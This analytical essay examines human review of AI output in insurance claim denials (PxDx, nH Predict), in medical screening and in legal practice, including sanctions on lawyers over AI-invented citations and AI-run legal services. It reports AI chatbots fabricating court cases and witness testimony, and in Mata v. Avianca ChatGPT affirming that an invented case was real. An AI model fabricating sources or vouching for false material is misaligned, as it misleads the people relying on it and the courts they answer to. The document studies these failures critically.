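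The court has decided little about how PxDx worked. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim reviewed by PxDx. Cigna's evidence was that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had received none. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He let the other three plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests, and two can also sue under California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, these claims survived because Cigna's rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

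At that stage a judge mostly takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so nobody has yet ruled on how long the doctors spent or whether their review was lawful. The plaintiffs also want to represent other Cigna members. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) allows written arguments on that request to continue until late February 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans. Lokken went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group accepts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it stopped covering his care and that people appealed on his behalf. His estate and seven other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary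 naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to cut off coverage for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies this.

UnitedHealth Group gives its own account of the program in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve further coverage but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict.

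Even if all of that is true, the software could still affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's need for care. Suppose a doctor makes every denial, and each review carries a 5% chance of a mistaken one. A patient who needs six weeks of care and has a review every two weeks faces three reviews and a 14% chance of wrongly losing coverage. With weekly reviews, the chance is 26%.

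The most quoted claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) points out that posts in September 2026 presented this as breaking news, but it comes from a lawsuit filed in November 2023. *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (Mealey's, 2026) correctly reports it as an allegation. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be treated as an error rate for all denials.

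ProPublica reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before treatment, and won about 80% of those appeals. Of every 1,000 refusals, members appealed about 200 and won about 160. Nobody re-examined the other 800. If the appeal decisions were right, anywhere from 16% to 96% of all refusals could have been wrong.

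In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left for later the question of whether nH Predict denied anyone coverage. Federal Medicare law had already displaced most of the plaintiffs' claims. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

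The order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, what savings UnitedHealth expected, and how its internal AI Review Board supervised it. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This does not show that the software caused the increase, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

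Lokken's family will wait a long time for a verdict. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, since on 1 September the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose further changes (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

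### What the law asks of the reviewing doctor

Both lawsuits depend heavily on promises that the insurers made. An insurer could avoid this kind of claim by promising less, unless the law requires a doctor to decide. When ProPublica published its report, California law already allowed only a licensed physician or other licensed professional, competent in the clinical issues involved, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law was much less specific about what that person had to do before signing.

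SB 1120, in force since January 2025, fills part of the gap. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may not let a tool rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the state can inspect how insurers use these tools. A doctor who saw only billing codes would struggle to meet these requirements. However, the law sets no minimum review time. It also does not cover Medicare Advantage plans or health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs both.

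Medicare Advantage has had similar rules since January 2024. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the decision. The plan must consider the patient's medical history, the doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes. In guidance from February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare said a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone; someone must first reassess the patient. Most of the denials in the Lokken case came before these rules took effect.

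In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy against using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI to replace physician review in coverage decisions. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a denial, and to audit their tools regularly, including after significant changes to a model. Doctors have a financial interest here, because a denial can leave them unpaid. But the audits would address a weakness in the existing rules, which focus more on who must review a denial than on whether the review works.

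The restrictions apply mainly to refusals. An insurer can let software approve claims on its own, and Cigna says that PxDx does so. This difference is reasonable because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without care. It also means that stricter review would not always lead to more careful refusals, because an insurer may simply pay a claim when a proper review would cost more than the bill, as Cigna apparently did with many small claims before PxDx.

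### How often reviewers catch mistakes

A law that requires a doctor to review software's output assumes that the doctor will notice when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

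| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group erred in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of those errors the radiologists would have made without them.

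Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who received the unaltered suggestions. Part of the difference may be because the first group lost good advice, not because they followed bad advice. The error rate was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate, though rarer errors might be even harder to catch because doctors would have less reason to be suspicious.

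Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were largest in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the people. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the comparison does not show that. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, the software 90%, and the two together 85%, the combination does worse than the software alone but still benefits a patient who would otherwise have only the doctor.

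A large Swedish trial found such a benefit in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women for breast cancer. In the usual method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of the low-risk ones while two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists could see what the software had marked. With the software, they detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% with the usual method, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the software-supported method cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

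These percentages need careful reading because they depend on how many cancers appeared between screenings, and that number was only 12% lower with AI, a difference that could be chance. For every 100 cancers in the usual group, radiologists found about 74 at screening and 26 appeared later. Among the same number of women in the AI group, the published figures imply about 95 found at screening and 23 later. That is about 21 more found at screening but only three fewer later, or 18 more cancers in total. Many of those 18 were probably found earlier than they would otherwise have been, which can help a patient, but some may never have caused harm.

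The trial is still good evidence that doctors and software can work well together. We can't tell from it how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught, because no group relied on software alone. Unlike in PxDx, a radiologist looked at every woman's images, and the time saved came from having fewer second readings.

### Review as protection for the system

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. They depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and most of the evidence suggests that people can't. An agency can adopt a flawed system and avoid responsibility for the results by pointing to the person who reviews it. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green says the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Before an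 agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to show that the proposed oversight works.

The Swedish results show that his pessimism does not apply everywhere, but his argument fits PxDx well if ProPublica's account is right. Many states required a doctor to review medical denials, and a former official who helped conceive the system said that Cigna's lawyers had approved it. The signature satisfied the requirement with very little effort. This counts against the claim that the need to assign responsibility holds back autonomous systems, because Cigna could name a responsible doctor for every denial and still, allegedly, leave the decision to software.

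The reviewing doctor may also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely control. Madeleine Elish, the anthropologist who coined the term, compares a person in this position to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Investigators and the press focused on the errors the pilots made after the autopilot disconnected, although years of relying on automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

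Cigna's medical directors signed the letters and could have taken the blame, but the patients sued the company. This seems to be typical so far. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examined 31 lawsuits and reports of harm involving medical AI in the United States and found no claim against a physician for a decision made with an AI tool. Most of the cases concerned insurers or state governments. The sample is small, and it counts the Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits twice each because they appear in two databases. Doctors who treat patients face more legal risk than those who review claims, since a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis can usually sue for malpractice.

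### Conditions for a real review

Time is the easiest condition to check. An insurer's computers can record how long each case was open, and a regulator can compare that with the time needed to read a typical file. At five minutes a case, a doctor can review about 90 cases in a working day, so a doctor who signs 3,000 a day is not reviewing them in any useful sense. But requiring a minimum time would not be enough, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

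The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. The codes on the bill did not show why van Terheyden needed the test, but the outside doctor who read his medical record could see the reason. Utah's reviewers, by contrast, judge prescription renewals mostly on information that Doctronic's software has collected. Reviewers could also read the record and write down a provisional decision before seeing the software's answer, as in the double-reading experiment.

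Competence means expertise in the condition concerned, as California and Medicare both require, and enough practice to keep it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, these doctors found at least one growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they began using it. The study was not randomised, and other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes should have them do some of the work unaided and should check their results.

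Reviewers' authority to refuse depends partly on how managers treat those who use it. A coordinator who is formally allowed to extend a patient's stay may not do so if each extension counts against her. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. The Lokken complaint alleges that naviHealth disciplined employees who departed from nH Predict's forecasts, which UnitedHealth denies. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce performance and disciplinary records for its care coordinators and medical directors, which may soon provide better evidence.

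An insurer can meet all of these conditions and still have reviewers who miss most errors, so it should also measure how often they override the software, though that rate alone doesn't show how many errors they catch. Suppose software proposes 10,000 denials, 500 of them wrong, and two doctors each review all 10,000 and overturn 100. One studies the files, and 90 of the denials she overturns are wrong. The other overturns denials at random and corrects about five. Both have an override rate of 1%, but the first doctor catches 18% of the wrong denials and the second catches about 1%.

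To tell them apart, the insurer could test doctors by adding denials to the queue that a panel of specialists has already judged wrong. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. If a doctor catches 45 out of 60 wrong denials, her true catch rate is probably between about 64% and 86%. At five minutes each, 60 test cases would take a doctor five hours. SB 1120 requires insurers to review how their software performs, but neither it nor the Medicare rules require them to test the doctors who check the software.

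## Lawyers punished for citations that AI invented

Insurers have little reason to test the doctors who check their software, and patients have no way to do so. A lawyer's court filing gets closer scrutiny, because the other side benefits from finding mistakes in it. Since 2023, opponents and judges have found many filings that cite court decisions invented by generative AI, an error known as hallucination. Courts have had little difficulty deciding who is responsible for these errors, because a named person submitted each filing.

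### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart hit his knee on an Avianca flight to New York. In January 2023 the airline asked a federal court to dismiss his lawsuit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

Steven Schwartz had handled the case from the start but could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filings. Their firm's research service gave them limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. When he asked for cases in support, the chatbot made them up. LoDuca read the resulting brief for flow and grammar and filed it on 1 March without looking up any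 of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. In April the judge, Kevin Castel, who had also looked for the cases without success, ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by saying he was on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was away. He then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with extracts from the supposed decisions attached. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a passenger who could not board his flight. The affidavit did not mention that Schwartz had looked for the full decision and failed to find it.

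Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT on 25 May, after Judge Castel had threatened LoDuca with sanctions. He submitted screenshots of the chatbot stating that *Varghese* was real. He first suggested that these answers had misled him, but later said that they had confirmed his suspicions. In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of one of the six invented decisions.

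### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who learns after filing that a cited case is fake and keeps relying on it also breaks the rule. The court can penalise the lawyer, and in all but exceptional circumstances must hold the firm jointly responsible, but the penalty may be no larger than deterrence requires.

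A lawyer does not break Rule 11 merely by getting the law wrong. Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he also had to find bad faith, which is harder to establish than carelessness. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the brief, and after that unreasonable conduct would have been enough. Castel found bad faith in LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry and in Schwartz's decision not to confirm what he had strong reason to suspect. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted in March or April what they had done. The lawyers were therefore sanctioned at least as much for standing by the fake cases as for citing them.

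LoDuca argued that he had trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. If that did not excuse him, trusting a chatbot could hardly excuse Schwartz. But Castel accepted that relying on others can be innocent. He distinguished this case from an earlier one in which a junior lawyer had repeated a client's false statement with no reason to doubt it. He also saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

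The American Bar Association took a similar position in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, which advises lawyers on generative AI but does not bind the state authorities that discipline them. Under the opinion, lawyers need to understand the limits of their tools, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A firm that has tested a program on a sample of contracts may need to check less of the program's work on the rest, but a lawyer who cites a case to a court has to make sure that the case exists and that the brief describes it accurately.

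The English High Court dealt with two such cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases for a homeless man seeking housing from a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers are responsible for AI research whether they do it themselves or rely on someone else's. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. It also said that guidance alone was not working and that the leaders of the profession had to take practical steps. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) shows that the problem has persisted, though its count includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

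### The sanctions of 2026

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined another lawyer, Stephen Aarons, $5,000, the same sum as in *Mata*, although much more was at stake. Aarons was appealing the murder conviction of Oscar Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the brief he filed contained testimony from four invented witnesses, false testimony attributed to three other people, and misleading accounts of two real decisions.

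Aarons admitted that he had checked none of this before signing and had not told his client about it. The court held him in contempt, referred him to the state's disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before it in the meantime. It also struck out the briefs and appointed a public defender, so Sandoval's appeal can start again.

A New York client lost its case because of its lawyer's errors. *Judge Defaults Trademark Defendant For Counsel’s Repeated Citations To Fake Cases* (Mealey's, 2026) describes Steven Feldman's defense of a company called Affable Avenue in a dispute over stolen and resold children's toys. He filed documents with non-existent cases or misattributed quotations three times. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment, meaning the company lost without a decision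 on the merits. She also struck out its submissions and awarded the other side its legal fees, according to the National Law Review.

Cases in Florida and Delaware show how much a lawyer's attitude can matter. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* emphasises that he was unapologetic. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who represents clients alongside colleagues from outside the area. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

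His position was a little like LoDuca's, since both men put their names to other lawyers' work. Sparing him gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes quickly. But a late draft is a poor excuse, because a lawyer without time to check a brief can ask for an extension or refuse to file it.

### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data analyst, keeps the best-known record of these decisions. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by late November. It contained 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

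Charlotin says his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. It covers the United States better than most countries because American court records are easier to obtain. Charlotin sells a tool that checks citations, which might give him a reason to exaggerate the problem, but he told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

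Part of the recent decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The November figures imply 2,217 cases from before October, but on 10 October the database listed 2,184 in total, according to the software company Vaquill AI. So he must have added at least 33 older cases in the following six weeks, and the latest quarter is probably the least complete.

The database also can't be used to work out how often AI-assisted filings contain fakes, because nobody knows how many filings are written with AI's help. The number of cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If lawyers and litigants had doubled their use of AI in that time, the rate of detected fakes per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by about 59%. The true rate might not have fallen at all if judges had become worse at spotting fakes.

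### Whether sanctions deter

*Mata* became news around the world, but some lawyers still did not learn from it. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls predicting that the story would "inoculate" many of them, and calls the prediction naive. Fines cannot deter lawyers who don't believe there is a risk. More than three years after Schwartz testified that he never thought a case could be made up, Aarons was still saying that he had not understood how far AI could invent facts.

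Small fines may not deter lawyers who do understand it either. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs three minutes to check each, so checking them all costs $300. If one unchecked brief in 50 led to a $5,000 fine, skipping the check would cost an average of $100 in fines. If each fine came with a suspension that cost the lawyer $100,000 in lost income, the average would rise to $2,100. Referring lawyers to disciplinary boards is therefore likely to deter them more than modestly raising the fines would, provided the boards act.

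The risk of losing a licence does not deter every lawyer. Shahryar Mazaheri, an Ontario lawyer already under suspension, used AI to prepare motions in his own disciplinary case and cited decisions that did not exist. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that the resulting costs order was the largest of its kind in Canada. The European Court of Human Rights went further and banned a Romanian lawyer in November over a submission full of errors, according to So (2026), in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.

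Courts can also put pressure on firms. Loudon (2026) reports that a New York appeals court fined one lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that avoided a sanction after training more than 200 employees and adopting an AI policy. The court fined only the lawyer responsible. Sparing firms that train their staff is sensible, but a policy guarantees little, since the lawyer fined in this case chaired the firm's AI subcommittee.

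The fall in cases during 2026 is at best weak evidence that sanctions work, because better software would have produced the same fall even if lawyers checked citations no more carefully than before.

### Clients and people without lawyers

Affable Avenue could sue Feldman for malpractice. But if a competent lawyer would have had only a 30% chance of winning the original case, the company may recover nothing for losing that chance, even though it was valuable. In another New York case, *Grymes v. Fodera*, a court rejected a party's request for judgment without a trial because the party's lawyer had cited an invented case. Ropes & Gray notes that the court rejected it "with prejudice", so the party could not correct the request and try again.

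Courts can usually protect the other side without punishing the client. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. His clients could continue with another lawyer. A default judgment seems justified only when the client knew about the fakes or took part. Clients sometimes share the blame for a bad case. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York appeals court fined a client $2,500 for pursuing a baseless appeal, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2026). His lawyer had to pay $5,000 for the fake citations and $2,500 for the appeal.

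Many people who file invented cases have no lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 60% are self-represented and 40% are lawyers. In Canada the self-represented share is 81%, according to Law Times. Rule 11 also applies to self-represented people, but they have no licence to lose and often cannot afford the advice that would have warned them. They can check on a free website whether a case exists, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a real case supports their argument.

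In June 2023, about a week before the ruling in *Mata*, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and imposed costs over two invented cases and other errors. That is a harsh response to a first mistake, because the claim itself might have been good. Courts could instead strike out the false citations, explain the problem and allow one corrected filing, keeping heavier penalties for people who do it again. Florida's new rules will at least give some warning. LaGrone (2026) reports in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* that lawyers and self-represented people will have to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate.

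### Why the signature works better here than in medicine

Like the doctors who signed Cigna's denials, the lawyers who signed these briefs were approving work that software had helped to produce. The lawyers faced far more scrutiny than the doctors because an opponent could check their citations against public records. Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks, and they could show that *Varghese* was fake without understanding how ChatGPT had produced it. When software misreads an X-ray, by contrast, a second radiologist may disagree about what the film shows, and the patient may not learn of the error for months.

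This advantage will shrink if AI tools stop inventing cases but continue to misdescribe real ones. The lawyer in Brinsa's account had attributed false quotations to real decisions. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. To find that kind of mistake, someone has to read the decision, which takes far longer than looking up its name. Invented testimony like Aarons's is also slower to check, because someone has to search the trial record.

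Being clearly responsible for their filings has not stopped lawyers from using AI as an assistant. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share who used it rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, the year after *Mata*. Lawyers know what the courts expect, and checking a citation usually takes much less time than the software saves. But an autonomous system could not file even a flawless brief in an American federal court on its own, because Rule 11 requires a lawyer or the party to sign it.

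## A law firm and an arbitrator that run on AI

In England, software can now prepare almost an entire lawsuit if a solicitor answers for its work. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. That November the non-profit American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. In both cases a named person takes responsibility for what the software produces, but the solicitor at Garfield has much more control over the software than the human arbitrator does.

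### How Garfield handles a debt

Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The idea came from Young's brother-in-law, a plumber whose customers sometimes did not pay.

Suppose a customer owes a plumber £3,000. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the plumber uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the claim is too old and, if the customer is a company, whether it appears to be solvent. The plumber can then send a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the customer disputes the debt, the software asks the plumber about the customer's reasons and drafts a reply.

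If she still does not pay, the software prepares a claim form and sends it to the county court electronically. In *Garfield Law*, an August 2025 podcast interview from the American Arbitration Association, Young describes the next stages. If the customer ignores the claim, the software applies for a default judgment. If she admits the debt but wants more time, it helps the plumber respond. If she defends the claim, it prepares him for compulsory telephone mediation and then a short hearing before a judge. It can write his argument for the hearing but can't speak in court.

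According to the Law Gazette, the SRA set several conditions. The software must not propose case law, which rules out the kind of error that got the lawyers in *Mata* into trouble. Clients lose little from this restriction, since small debt claims usually depend on facts. The software also can't take any step until the client approves it. As its own safeguard, Garfield uses ordinary code, not a language model, to apply fixed rules such as time limits and the £10,000 cap.

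The client's approval is a good check on the facts but a poor check on the law. The plumber knows whether he fitted the boiler, but probably not whether the letter demands the right rate of interest. If the software wrongly classifies his claim as too old, he gets no letter to approve and may never discover the mistake.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* states that named solicitors answer for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. Utah, by contrast, promised not to discipline the prescribers whose names appear on Doctronic's renewals. Young, the firm's compliance officer, says he is accountable to both the regulator and the courts. He is not much of a moral crumple zone, because he helped to design the software and can change it.

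At first Young checked every output himself, but he planned to check only a sample once he was confident in the results. Users started about 600 claims in roughly the first year, or about 11 a week. If each claim produced four documents and he spent ten minutes on each document, checking them all would take about seven hours a week. Ten times as many claims would take more than 70 hours. Sampling could miss rare mistakes, as in Utah, but here the client still sees every document, and in a defended case an opponent and a judge see them too.

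A client who loses money through the firm's mistake can sue it for negligence. Unlike Doctronic in Utah, firms that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises must have professional indemnity insurance on at least the SRA's minimum terms, under its *Participating Insurer's Agreement*. For a limited company such as Garfield, those terms require at least £3 million of cover per claim, and the cover must continue for six years after a firm closes.

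Garfield won its first trial in May 2026. Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI’s first court victory* (2026) reports that Garfield's client, a freelance human resources consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court. She paid Garfield about £400, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*. A human barrister argued her case in a three-hour hearing and defeated a counterclaim.

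One win is weak evidence that the software is good, since the barrister may deserve much of the credit and the court has not published its judgment. The Law Gazette reports that Garfield had recovered £500,000 for its users by June, or about £830 for each claim they had started, though some of those claims were presumably still in progress. It would be more useful to know how often the software rejects good claims or drafts bad ones, compared with an ordinary firm of solicitors.

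### American rules on practising law

A firm like Garfield would struggle to open in most of the United States. Each state licenses individual lawyers and forbids anyone else to practise law, and most stop non-lawyers from owning law firms. England reserves only certain tasks for authorised people, including conducting litigation, and the SRA can authorise a firm as well as a solicitor. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, told Garfield's founders that she knew of no American jurisdiction ready to approve such a service. But some states are loosening their rules. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* cites reforms in Utah and Arizona that allow new types of legal provider, including some based on technology.

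The best-known American attempt was DoNotPay, which began by helping drivers contest parking tickets and later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In early 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have a defendant in traffic court repeat answers that an AI gave through an earpiece. He dropped the plan after state bar officials, by his account, threatened him with prosecution.

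In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused DoNotPay of claiming, without having tested it, that its service could replace a lawyer. The FTC also alleged that the company had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The settlement dealt with DoNotPay's advertising and did not resolve whether its software was practising law without a licence. An Illinois law firm had tried to raise that question in a lawsuit, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay harmed it.

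In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman who wanted to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Nippon says it had to pay lawyers to deal with her filings. OpenAI could argue, as HeartWise did, that it only supplied a tool and somebody else made the decisions. But HeartWise gave its reports to doctors, who could have judged them, while many people who ask ChatGPT about the law have no legal training.

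Licensing rules meant to protect people from bad advice may in this case expose them to it. The rules keep out a firm that would offer a responsible solicitor and insurance, while anyone can ask a general chatbot to write the same letter. Young says English regulators and judges worried about people relying on such chatbots in court, and that this was one reason the SRA was willing to consider Garfield.

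### The AI arbitrator

Suppose a subcontractor claims $60,000 for extra work on an office building, and the contractor replies that nobody approved the work in writing. The subcontractor pays $2,500 to file the case under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). The contractor has ten working days to respond. If it does not agree to the AI process, the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration, assuming the parties' contract provides for it.

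If the contractor agrees, each side submits its arguments and evidence. The software summarises them, and both sides check the summaries. It also picks a human arbitrator from the roster of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). Either side can have the arbitrator replaced by objecting on grounds such as bias. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the software then lists the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses them, and takes the arbitrator's comments on its analysis. Next, it drafts an award, which is the decision with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. The award is due within five working days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

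The American Arbitration Association trained the software on its own past construction awards and on further examples that experts had labelled, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The software accepts only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) maintains that its software does not decide cases. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any errors. Under the AAA's rules, however, the parties consent to have the software "make a preliminary decision". KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns that arbitrators may rely too heavily on the software's analysis. That risk is real, because an arbitrator who receives a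 complete, well-organised draft has a strong incentive to sign it. The $2,500 fee also limits how long the review can take. It covers the AAA's costs as well as the arbitrator's pay, and even if all of it went to an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour, it would pay for only about six hours. Here too, arbitrators could reduce the risk by recording a provisional decision before seeing the software's analysis.

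The system has had little use so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The AAA advertises that the system resolves disputes 20–25% faster and cuts costs by at least 35%, but those figures came from tests rather than real disputes, and the AAA first published them in October 2025, before the launch.

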